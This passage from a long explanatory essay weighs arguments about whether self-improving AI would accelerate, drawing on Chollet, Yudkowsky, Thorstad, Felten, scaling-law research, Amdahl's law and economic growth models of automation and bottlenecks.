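The 2017 essay describes where the friction comes from. Education takes longer as knowledge accumulates, and researchers specialise in ever narrower fields. A system with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them. If one part improves itself, the parts around it become bottlenecks. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen described a related "complexity brake" in 2011. He argued that the deeper scientists look into a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge and the more complicated theories they need to explain it.

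Step 3 is the most vulnerable. Chollet reasonably rejects patent counts as a measure of progress because they mostly track how many people work in a field. But he relies instead on a general impression of how much physicists have learned, and whether progress looks linear depends heavily on the measure. The pattern varied in the cases where Bloom and colleagues had a long series of direct measurements. Life expectancy rose linearly, but chip density grew exponentially for over four decades, about five times as fast as research effort.

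Chollet supports step 4 with a small simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required, both between 0 and 100. Researchers enter one at a time. Each has 100 points of effort to use over a career and chooses the remaining discoveries that give the greatest total impact. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decrease and concludes that exponentially growing resources produce linear progress.

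His numbers do not show an exponential decrease, in which each researcher would achieve the same fraction of the previous one's impact. The second achieves 39 percent of the first's impact, and the third 79 percent of the second's. The running totals (801, 1,111 and 1,357) lie within about 2 percent of a square-root curve, on which four times as many researchers achieve twice as much. This corresponds to a β of 2. Returns diminish steeply at that value, but exponential growth in the number of researchers would still produce exponential progress, at half the rate, as long as good discoveries remained plentiful.

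Chollet's model of a self-improving AI assumes from the start that the impact of successive discoveries decreases exponentially. If each discovery has half the impact of the one before, their total impact can never exceed twice that of the first. The AI's speed depends on that total, so its speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking. Chalmers's series of improvements, which approaches a limit about 21 percent above its starting point, has the same form. Chollet's model therefore assumes a ceiling and derives stagnation from it. Chollet allows that growth could look exponential for some time if the AI begins with many large discoveries ahead of it.

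He also anticipates the objection that new paradigms open up new discoveries, as the transistor did. He answers that paradigms also come from a finite pool and get harder to find. That may be true, but his evidence is the same simulation, applied to paradigms instead of discoveries.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In the history that Chollet describes, scientists acquired better tools and more colleagues, but their brains stayed much the same. Yudkowsky's answer, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, relies largely on this fact. He compares human beings to cars of a single make and model, with small differences in size and ornament. No human brain can hold all of science, and every newborn has to start learning from nothing, whereas computers can copy knowledge from one another. So the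 friction that slows human science may slow an AI system less.

Yudkowsky broadly agrees that science has recently progressed linearly. He mainly blames human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to hamper a single unified AI system. He offers no measurements, and the evidence on institutions is too thin to show how much of the decline they explain. He disputes Chollet's more general claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, because the world economy has done so. Jones's equation supports him on this point, since it allows steady exponential growth despite rising difficulty.

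Yudkowsky uses examples from outside the history of science to show what better minds can do. He points out that even the cleverest chimpanzees never built rockets, yet nobody could have inferred from this that people would not reach the Moon. The chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online, so adding more minds is not always enough to match a better one. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, surpassed in three days what human players had learned over generations.

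Go is an unusually favourable domain, because a program can play millions of games entirely on a computer and each game ends with a clear result. Much scientific research requires slow experiments whose results are open to interpretation. AI research lies between the two, because its experiments run on computers but the large ones take considerable time and money. The chess match is also limited as evidence, because it compares one expert with a crowd of mostly weaker players on a task that is hard to divide up. Neither example shows how much faster a field would advance if all its researchers became more able.

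Yudkowsky also points out that human ancestors' brains grew over the last few million years, even though brains use a lot of energy. He infers that extra brain tissue brought increasing returns over that period. If he is right, intelligence did not have sharply diminishing returns between the common ancestor with chimpanzees and modern humans. But those returns were in survival and reproduction, and the returns to research could behave quite differently.

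Yudkowsky also considers AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast while their computers run at the same speed. He guesses that progress might speed up fiftyfold, because the researchers would have to make do with smaller experiments. If the computers became a thousand times as fast and the researchers did not, he would expect at most a fivefold gain. Averaged over that range, these guesses imply an elasticity of about 0.57 for researcher speed and at most about 0.23 for computer speed, so he too expected strongly diminishing returns to either input alone. The guesses date from 2017 and concern faster minds, which may differ from better ones. They still conflict with Chollet's view that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI.

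### Does history test a better researcher?

Chollet can reply that researchers did improve, because he regards human intelligence as mostly external, stored in books, computers and institutions. A physicist with a computer can solve problems that no physicist could have solved in 1900, so in his view civilisation has been improving its own intelligence for centuries.

Chips are probably the best historical test of that view, because engineers use computers to design the next generation of chips. Bloom and colleagues' figures show that better tools alone did not sustain the growth rate. Companies had to increase their research effort 18-fold to maintain it, even with whatever help the engineers got from better computers. But people still chose the designs and solved the unexpected problems, and their number grew only as fast as companies could hire them. The chip record therefore doesn't show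 what happens when machines can replace the engineers.

A β estimated from historical data also reflects both the depletion of easy discoveries, which would affect any researcher, and the growing amount of training researchers need, which AI might largely avoid. Even Thorstad accepts that artificial systems excel at handling large stocks of knowledge. If training accounts for much of β, the exponent could be noticeably lower for AI research than for human research in the same field. How much lower cannot be determined from Bloom and colleagues' figures, because they do not separate the two effects.

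The equation for idea production treats research effort as a single total, which is adequate as long as the researchers of one period are about as able as those of the next. Counting a more capable AI system as some number of human researchers would underestimate its effect if it could have ideas that no number of humans would reach, and overestimate its effect if progress depends mainly on waiting for experiments. History can't settle the question, because no field has ever replaced its researchers with much more intelligent ones.

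There is good evidence for a positive β across many mature technologies, and anyone who forecasts that AI research will not get harder needs a specific reason. But the values of β from human research are not direct estimates for AI research, and they differ by a factor of 17 between chips and the whole economy. Yudkowsky's objection widens the range of plausible outcomes, but it does not by itself show that better minds would overcome the rising difficulty.

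### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad makes the fullest philosophical case for scepticism. He attacks the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this is an extraordinary claim, which needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that its defenders have not supplied it. He does not claim that it is physically impossible.

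Rising difficulty is one of his main reasons for doubt. He adds that a single bottleneck could slow the whole process, and that physical limits will rule out some improvements. For example, the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and factories to make them cost billions of dollars. He also doubts that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips increased about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

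Thorstad then examines the arguments for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers defends it with the example of Alan Turing. He suggests that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made a large difference to what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. The example also compares Turing's design ability with the intelligence of what he designed. For the loop to continue, the machine has to be a better designer than its maker, and Turing's computer could not design anything.

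The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more detailed argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He expresses the rate of improvement as quality-weighted design effort divided by "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. This has the same form as R^λ / A^β, except that Bostrom leaves open how recalcitrance changes as the system improves. He suggests several reasons it might stay low. For example, engineers who first reached human-level AI by simulating a brain could quickly find ways to simplify the simulation. Thorstad agrees that such early gains are plausible, but sees no reason to think they would last long enough to produce a superintelligence. Bostrom himself accepts that improvements to brain simulations might soon bring diminishing returns.

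The objection that Turing's example samples one point on a long curve also has some force against Thorstad's own evidence. Most of the historical series cover limited stretches of progress by human researchers. Crop yields have not grown by orders of magnitude, so they provide little information about technologies that improve that much. Chips have improved by more than six orders of magnitude, and the returns to research remained high over that range, at least on average and until 2014.

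Thorstad argues that even slowly diminishing productivity severely slows progress when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. This is correct, but the research effort compounds too. With λ at 1 and the β of computer chips, effort has to grow only as fast as A^0.2 to keep the growth rate constant, so a three-million-fold improvement requires about 20 times the effort. With the β of the US economy, effort has to grow as fast as A^3.4, so doubling A requires more than ten times the effort.

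## Why exponential inputs can look like linear progress

Chollet's claim that science progresses linearly rests on his impression of physics. Computer chess is a similar case with better data. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used it against Good's argument in *Singularity Skepticism 2* (2018), a post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The Elo ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, even though computing power and the performance of chess algorithms both grew exponentially.

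Felten asked what would follow if designing machines were like playing chess. In his model, a machine's intelligence, I, improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt = log I

Intelligence then grows roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than linear growth. If intelligence takes one year to rise from 10 to 100, it takes about six years to rise from 100 to 1,000 and about 45 to rise from 1,000 to 10,000. When intelligence is at 100, a one percent increase in it raises the yearly improvement by only 0.22 percent, well below the one percent threshold for acceleration, and this percentage keeps falling as intelligence rises.

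Felten found it very plausible that this is how machine design works, though he did not claim to know it. He argued that anyone who predicts an explosion has to explain why machine design would not work this way.

### Why chess needs exponentially more computing power

Chess programs choose a move by looking ahead, and the number of possible continuations multiplies with every turn. With ten options per turn, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 continuations, and looking six ahead means a million. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) give this explanation in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They found that in programs from 1957 to 2019, ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points on average.

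They found the same pattern in four other fields. Ten times the computing power was associated with 246 more rating points in Go and with three-day weather forecasts that were a third of a degree more accurate. In protein folding, it was associated with 6.7 more points on a 100-point accuracy scale. For the oil company BP, it raised the share of successful wells by 43 percentage points, but with computing power held constant, that share fell by 14 points a year as the easier wells ran out.

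Thompson and colleagues estimate that computing power accounts for 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings. This probably overstates the effect of hardware, because faster machines usually ran newer and better-written programs. The same paper cites a study that found a modern program on a single 1994 computer would have matched Kasparov, several years before IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat him. But the logarithmic pattern does not depend on the 88 percent estimate, since Deep Blue's engineers expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed.

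### Ratings and odds

Elo is a logarithmic scale, so some of Felten's readers objected that a linear rise in it is really an exponential rise in quality. Replying in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he accepted that the exponential of the Elo rating, which he called "ExpElo", predicts results equally well.

Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into evenly spaced classes 200 points wide. These are good reasons for using Elo to describe chess players, but they have no bearing on how fast a machine would design other machines, which his model depends on.

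The same chess results lead to different predictions depending on the scale used to measure ability. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the 242 points that Thompson and colleagues found for each tenfold increase in computing power multiply the odds by about four. The odds therefore grow as computing power to the power 0.6. If design ability resembles the odds instead of the rating, Felten's equation becomes dI/dt = I^0.6, and intelligence grows as t^2.5. The square of the odds ranks players in the same order, but using it would raise the exponent to 1.2, and intelligence would then reach infinity in finite time.

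Felten also expected progress in chess to level off on either scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly. A program that makes a mistake in one percent of its moves and plays fifty moves a game will play about half its games perfectly. It should therefore score at least 25 percent against a perfect opponent, which puts it at most 200 points below perfection. Felten cited research that put perfect play at around 3,600 points, when the best programs stood at 3,400 to 3,500. A bakery that cuts waste faces the same kind of ceiling. Chess has one because its rules are fixed and every position has a best move, so its ceiling is little evidence of where one for AI research might lie.

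One commenter on Felten's post went further and argued that only the ranking of players is real, which makes any numerical measure of their quality arbitrary. Felten accepted this was arguably right for chess. He thought error rates were a more natural measure for many other AI systems, and devoted Freedom to Tinker's *Singularity Skepticism 4* (2018) to them. But the same change in error rate can also be measured in different ways. A system that improves from 98 to 99 percent accuracy has gained one percentage point, or halved its errors. If a job needs a hundred correct steps in a row, the same improvement raises the chance of finishing it from 13 to 37 percent.

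### Scaling laws for neural networks

For language models, the usual error measure is the loss, which is larger the worse a model predicts the next piece of text. A scaling law relates the loss to the resources used in training. In its simplest form,

loss = E + k / C^a

where C is training compute and k and a are constants estimated from experiments. E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable.

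The laws date from 2020, when Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They assumed no floor and found that a was about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They included a floor and found a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Their estimates imply an a of about 0.15, so halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about ninety times the compute. Much of the difference between a million and ninety comes from measuring the loss from the floor instead of from zero.

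Cunningham and colleagues still treat the 2022 law as the basic model of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, companies have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Cunningham and colleagues say scaling laws for this stage are largely unpublished. One exception is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. It found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, and that the level at which they flatten depends on the training method.

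A company can also use more inference compute, which lets a trained model reason for longer before it answers. Ord compared this approach with scaling up reinforcement learning in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using charts that OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models. By his reading, raising a model's success rate from 20 to 80 percent took about 100 times the inference compute, or about 10,000 times the compute for reinforcement learning. The charts had logarithmic axes for compute, so these steep increases looked like steady progress. A company pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

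Ord's figures suggest that the newer ways of improving AI also need exponentially more compute for each equal step in benchmark scores. However, the figures come from a few early models, and better training methods can reduce the compute needed to reach a given score.

### The same progress on two scales

Lower loss and higher benchmark scores are both poor measures of how much more a model can do. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 has 150 points and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, rising as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty and reaching 50 percent when the two are equal. They then find the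 capabilities and difficulties that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, although this method doesn't assume any particular relationship between the two. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 6.5 ECI points for each e-fold of compute (a multiplication by 2.72), or about 15 points for each tenfold increase.

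The research organisation METR instead measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The writer Ramez Naam, who doubts that self-improvement will run away, reports Epoch's rule of thumb that five more ECI points roughly double this length. Neither he nor Cunningham and colleagues combine this rule with the estimate that ten times the compute adds fifteen points. Fifteen points would double the length three times, so ten times the compute lets models complete tasks about eight times as long. Task length therefore grows roughly as compute to the power 0.9.

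The table applies both estimates to an imaginary model that starts with 100 ECI points and can complete one-minute tasks.

| Training compute | ECI | ECI points per extra unit of compute | Task length | Minutes per extra unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 1 minute | – |
| 10 | 115 | 1.7 | 8 minutes | 0.8 |
| 100 | 130 | 0.17 | 64 minutes | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 0.017 | 8.5 hours | 0.5 |

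Between the second row and the last, the return on an extra unit of compute falls a hundredfold when measured in ECI points, but by about a third when measured in task length. People who say that AI has sharply diminishing returns to compute may therefore be describing the same models as people who say that returns are nearly proportional.

The exponent of 0.9 is probably too high for compute alone. Models trained with more compute usually came later and had better algorithms, so comparing all models counts some of the gains from algorithms as gains from compute. Ho and colleagues avoided this by comparing models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each trained with a single recipe. Their average slope and their formula for converting capability into task length give an exponent of about 0.6.

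Even that figure is uncertain, because the three families have different slopes. Any past progress that compute doesn't explain must be attributed to algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability had been falling by a factor of 4, 5 or 20 each year, depending on which family they used.

### Justifying the axis

A curve fitted to a series of scores can show whether progress is speeding up only if equal distances on the vertical axis stand for equal amounts of capability. Anyone who argues from the curve's shape therefore has to justify the axis first. This requirement is much harder to meet for AI capability than for distance travelled, because a kilometre is the same length anywhere on the road.

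Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. The spacing between models depends partly on the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues chose for its simplicity. A different curve could move some models closer together and others further apart while leaving their ranking almost unchanged.

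Task length has real units and a true zero, so "twice as long" has a clear meaning, but a model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as capable. By Ho and colleagues' formula, GPT-4 could complete tasks of about 4 minutes, and the later OpenAI models o1, o3 and GPT-5 tasks of about 46, 108 and 181 minutes. The step from o3 to GPT-5 was much larger in minutes than the step from GPT-4 to o1, but only about a fifth as large on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. Most people who used these models would probably find the comparison on the capability scale more natural, but that is a judgement about what "capable" means, and no benchmark can confirm it.

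The length of task a model can complete also depends on the kind of task. Naam estimates from the rule of thumb that one recent OpenAI model should complete four-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, but OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks put the length at that success rate at about 15 minutes.

A sudden change of pace is more informative than a gradual bend. Any smooth rescaling multiplies the rates of progress just before and just after the change by the same factor, so if progress suddenly doubles in speed on one scale, it also doubles on the other scales. Epoch AI reports such a change in April 2024, when growth in the best ECI score became about 90 percent faster.

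However, this evidence is weaker than it looks. If newer benchmarks test the kind of reasoning that newer models specialise in, the scale may have changed at about that time. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data without any acceleration, it produced false positives in 38 percent of cases on average.

Whether AI improvement has diminishing returns, in the sense that matters for an intelligence explosion, depends on how much a more capable system adds to research. Neither the straight line in Felten's chart nor the exponential rise in task length shows how large that contribution is.

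### Why the units cancel

Algorithmic efficiency doesn't have capability's problem of scale, because it is measured by the compute needed for a given result. The feedback loop runs from better algorithms to faster improvement of those algorithms. Capability is only an intermediate step, so the scale used to measure it doesn't affect the loop's total strength.

Suppose that algorithms become ten times as efficient and, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, that this improves the next model as much as ten times the compute would. The new model then gains 15 ECI points, or completes tasks eight times as long. Suppose also that using this model quadruples research effort. The table expresses these two steps as elasticities. Its first row defines capability as the exponential of the ECI, as Cunningham and colleagues do, so each additional point multiplies capability by 2.72.

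| Measure of capability | Rise in capability from 1 percent more efficiency | Rise in research effort from 1 percent more capability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the ECI | 6.5 percent | 0.09 percent | 0.6 |
| Task length | 0.9 percent | 0.67 percent | 0.6 |

Switching from one scale to the other makes the first step look seven times as strong and the second step one-seventh as strong. Their product stays the same, because ten times the efficiency produces four times the research effort no matter which scale measures the model in between. The two elasticities can therefore be multiplied only if they are measured on the same scale.

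Felten's argument needs to specify whether equal steps in capability add to research effort or multiply it. Suppose that each tenfold gain in efficiency (A) raises a system's rating by the same number of points, as in chess. If each step adds a fixed amount of research effort, effort grows only as the logarithm of A, while difficulty grows as A^β. For any positive β, difficulty eventually outgrows effort and progress slows. If each step multiplies research effort by a fixed factor, effort grows as a power of A and may keep up with difficulty or overtake it. In both cases, ratings plotted against the logarithm of efficiency would form a straight line.

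Evidence on this second step is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues derive one rough estimate from a 2023 study of how far extra inference compute can make up for less training. It implies that improving a model by one ECI point adds as much research work as running 16 to 35 percent more copies of the old model. They consider the estimate out of date, and it combines results from different tasks and generations of models. It also compares AI workers only with other AI workers. If a shortage of chips is already delaying a laboratory's experiments, 35 percent more AI workers may add far less than 35 percent to its research effort.

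## How one slow input can hold back a fast system

Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts come to take up most of the time. A laboratory that gains AI workers but no chips faces this problem. The simplest version of the idea is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose that a research project takes 100 days and that AI can do nine-tenths of the work ten times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 9, but the other 10 days stay as they were. The project now takes 19 days, so it runs about 5.3 times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, 10 days would still remain, and the project would run ten times as fast. In general, if a share p of the work runs s times as fast, then

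overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI ten times as fast | AI a hundred times as fast | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, the share of the work it can do matters more than its speed. In the middle row, increasing the speed-up from a hundredfold to infinite barely helps, but the larger share in the last row raises the limit tenfold.

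Rising difficulty increases the work each improvement needs, while a bottleneck limits how fast that work gets done. The time an improvement takes is the work divided by the speed, so the two effects multiply. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work instantly, but each improvement needs twice as much work as the last. The first five improvements then take 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 days, and the fifth takes longer than the 100 days the first would have taken without AI. Automating the last tenth would not stop the work from doubling, and the tenfold limit on speed would remain even if the doubling stopped.

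Cunningham and colleagues also separate rising difficulty from bottlenecks. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies several factors, including the returns to research, r, which reflects rising difficulty, and the response of research effort to better AI, which reflects bottlenecks. Even a high r, such as the value of about 5 for computer chips, is not enough if better AI adds almost nothing to research effort.

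### The elasticity of substitution

How tightly a slow input limits the whole depends on how well other inputs can stand in for it. A builder who is short of carpenters can buy ready-made frames, but a bus company that is short of drivers can't make up for it with more buses. Economists describe the whole range of cases with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function. For two inputs, X and Z, it is

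Y = (a × X^ρ + (1 − a) × Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Y is output, a is the weight of X, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If X becomes one percent cheaper relative to Z, buyers raise the ratio of X to Z by σ percent. When σ is zero, they keep the ratio fixed, as with buses and drivers.

Take two equally weighted inputs and a σ of 0.5. Then ρ is −1, and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.5 / X + 0.5 / Z)

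If both inputs start at 1, output is also 1. If only X then grows, 0.5 / X shrinks towards zero, but Z still contributes 0.5 to the denominator. Output approaches 1 / 0.5 = 2, so even an infinite supply of X only doubles it. This is Amdahl's formula again, with inputs in place of speeds and weights in place of shares of the work.

The next table keeps Z at 1 and lets X grow.

| X | Output if σ is 0.25 | Output if σ is 0.5 | Output if σ is 1 | Output if σ is 2 |
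|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.26 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Infinite | 1.26 | 2 | No limit | No limit |

When the elasticity of substitution between X and Z is below 1, the inputs are complementary and the scarce one caps output. Above 1, each input can replace the other, so output keeps growing with X and would be positive even without any Z. At exactly 1, output still has no cap, but production needs some of both inputs.

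When σ is below 1, early returns are a poor guide to later ones. In the 0.5 column, one percent more X adds 0.5 percent to output at the start, 0.09 percent when X is 10, and 0.01 percent when X is 100. Cunningham and colleagues use an equation of the same form to explain why a growth spurt can stall. If training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes only one of them more efficient, overall efficiency can at most double.

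In AI research, the two inputs would be research labour and computing power, and the estimates do not show whether σ is above or below 1.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that the sectors with the fastest productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. In farming, for example, machines made food cheap, but people did not eat much more of it. They spent a smaller share of their income on food and a larger share on services such as teaching and care, where productivity grows slowly. Growth in the whole economy then depends more and more on the slow sectors, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. The formula predicts this when σ is below 1, because a one percent fall in price then raises purchases by less than one percent, so total spending on the cheaper good falls.

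In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied Baumol's idea to automation and concluded that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". For example, computers became more than a hundred billion times as fast between 1943 and 2016, but economic growth did not speed up. The efficiency of power plants improved only modestly over the same period, and thermodynamics limits how much further it can rise.

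In Aghion and colleagues' model, production requires many complementary tasks. Moving tasks from people to machines raises the share of income that goes to machine owners, but the growing supply of machines makes their output cheaper, which lowers that share. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and people still earn about two-thirds of all income even as their share of the tasks approaches zero, because the work they do is scarce.

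Aghion and colleagues then applied the same model to research. If ideas get harder to find, automating some research tasks once raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. Continual automation raises the growth rate too, because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If σ is 0.5 and the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 5 percent a year, effective research effort grows by 10 percent a year. Half of that growth comes from having more researchers on each remaining task, and half from having fewer slow tasks to hold back the rest. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, algorithmic efficiency would grow by 20 percent a year without any new researchers. That rate would stay constant, so this kind of automation makes growth faster but doesn't make it accelerate.

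### When automation still leads to explosive growth

Aghion and colleagues describe four ways in which AI could make the growth rate rise without limit, or even make output infinite by some date:

- Machines do every task in the production of goods. Output is then proportional to the number of machines, and more output pays for more machines. If technology also keeps improving, the growth rate rises without limit, but output never becomes infinite.
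- Machines do every task in research. Output becomes infinite in finite time if β is below 1, so that past discoveries help on balance.
- Machines do only some of the tasks, but σ is 1. Half the tasks in both production and research would be enough if β is 0.5 and output rises in proportion to technology.
- An AI system improves its own cognitive abilities until they explode. Output follows only if production can do without physical tasks, or if the AI can speed up innovation in physical tasks without limit.

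When σ is below 1, the first two routes require machines to do every task. This requirement depends heavily on σ. In the third route, where σ is 1, automating only some tasks can be enough.

Full automation would not remove every bottleneck, since an essential process may be close to a physical limit. Aghion and colleagues also describe a less obvious bottleneck involving profits. Suppose each innovation replaces the last, and machines do the first step of each but people must do the second. As the machines get faster, each innovation earns money for a shorter time before it is replaced. Companies then have less reason to pay for the human step, and innovation tapers off. This effect occurs only if people remain necessary and the research is done for profit, so public funding would weaken it.

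### Weak links and simulated growth

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 model and changed Romer's equation so that ideas could get harder to find, calls the slow, essential tasks weak links. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 model of economic development, the O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones accepts that automating intelligence may well accelerate economic growth, but he expects weak links to delay most of the gains. People have access to 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, partly because they must still decide which hypotheses to test. Jones's slides for a talk of the same name include radiology as another example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton advised against training more radiologists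 because he expected AI to read the scans. There are now more radiologists than before, and they are paid more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculated how much such weak links matter. They started with an extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of gross domestic product (GDP), then

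new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | GDP gain if σ is 0.25 | GDP gain if σ is 0.5 | GDP gain if σ is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2 percent of GDP | 0.7 percent | 2 percent | 6 percent |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 14 percent | 50 percent | 238 percent |
| Half of all inputs | 26 percent | 100 percent | 700 percent |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which infinitely productive cognitive work raises GDP by only 18 percent. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), the published version of Jones's essay assumes that cognitive work makes up half of all inputs and finds a gain of 19 percent, which is what the formula gives at a σ of 0.2. The table shows how much these modest results depend on σ. At a σ of 0.75, output would still be capped, but at several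 times today's GDP.

To simulate growth over time, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines have taken over tasks. No statistical agency records this, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was in different years. They call this step "heroic". By ChatGPT's estimates, the automated share of tasks in US private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. From these figures, Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, that gap falls to 0.1 points.

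They also estimated what would have happened if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 percent of productivity growth since then would not have happened, or 57 percent if σ is 0.1. As in Amdahl's law, extending machines to more tasks mattered more than speeding them up at their existing ones.

In simulations of the future, automation speeds up the search for ideas, which in turn speeds up automation. Ideas also get harder to find, with λ set to 1 and β set to 3. In one scenario AI continues the historical pattern, and in the other all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have.

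| | AI continues the historical pattern | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2 percent a year | 4.2 percent a year |
| Growth later | 2.5 percent a year by 2075 | Above 6 percent by 2030, nearly 10 percent by 2040 |
| Long-run result if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero | Growth approaches 19 percent a year, very slowly | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

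In the first scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at its old rate. Jones and Tonetti also varied the share of tasks that machines never take over. If people must always do 3 percent of the tasks, growth eventually drops to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. If machines take over everything, growth explodes. Yet in the first scenario these paths look the same for about 75 years, so no one could tell from decades of growth statistics which path the economy was on.

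The slow start is a sturdier result than the long-run one. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the whole feedback loop in a single number, and growth explodes if it exceeds 1. It is 0.95 in the first scenario and 2.06 in the second. In their approximate version, the number is

(0.5 + yearly automation rate / (1 − σ)) / 3

where the 0.5 is the yearly improvement of people and the 3 is the initial growth of total output, both in percent. With an automation rate of 1.7 percent and a σ of 0.3, the result is just under 1. If nothing else changed, a σ of 0.33 would push it over the threshold. Nobody knows σ that precisely, so the model can't establish whether growth would eventually explode, only that an explosion starting from today's conditions would take a long time to build.

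The paper is preliminary, and its numbers have changed between versions. Its model also uses the same production process for goods and ideas, so research automates no faster than the rest of the economy. This is a serious limitation when applying the results to AI self-improvement, because an AI company doesn't need robots that can rewire a house to automate its own research, most of which happens on computers. Slow GDP growth also would not rule out rapid change in particular sectors. Coey (2025) points out that cost disease can cause aggregate growth to stagnate while AI transforms large parts of the economy and greatly raises living standards.

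### Ways around a weak link

Critics of the weak-link argument reply that machines will keep taking over the remaining tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts that robots will match ordinary human workers by about 2030 and that the economy will grow at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It compares that growth rate with 13 percent in the fastest scenario of what appears to be a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper.

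This reply works only if machines take over nearly every task. At a σ of 0.3, infinitely productive machines in 95 percent of tasks would raise output only 3.6-fold if nothing else changed, and in 99.5 percent, they would raise it less than tenfold. In the simulation by Aghion and colleagues, a steady decline in human tasks produced steady growth, so growth accelerates only if the decline speeds up or human tasks reach zero. Bayesian Investor expects this because AI has progressed rapidly at cognitive tasks, as METR has measured, and assumes that physical tasks will follow. The forecast depends mostly on that assumption, which METR's measurements do not test.

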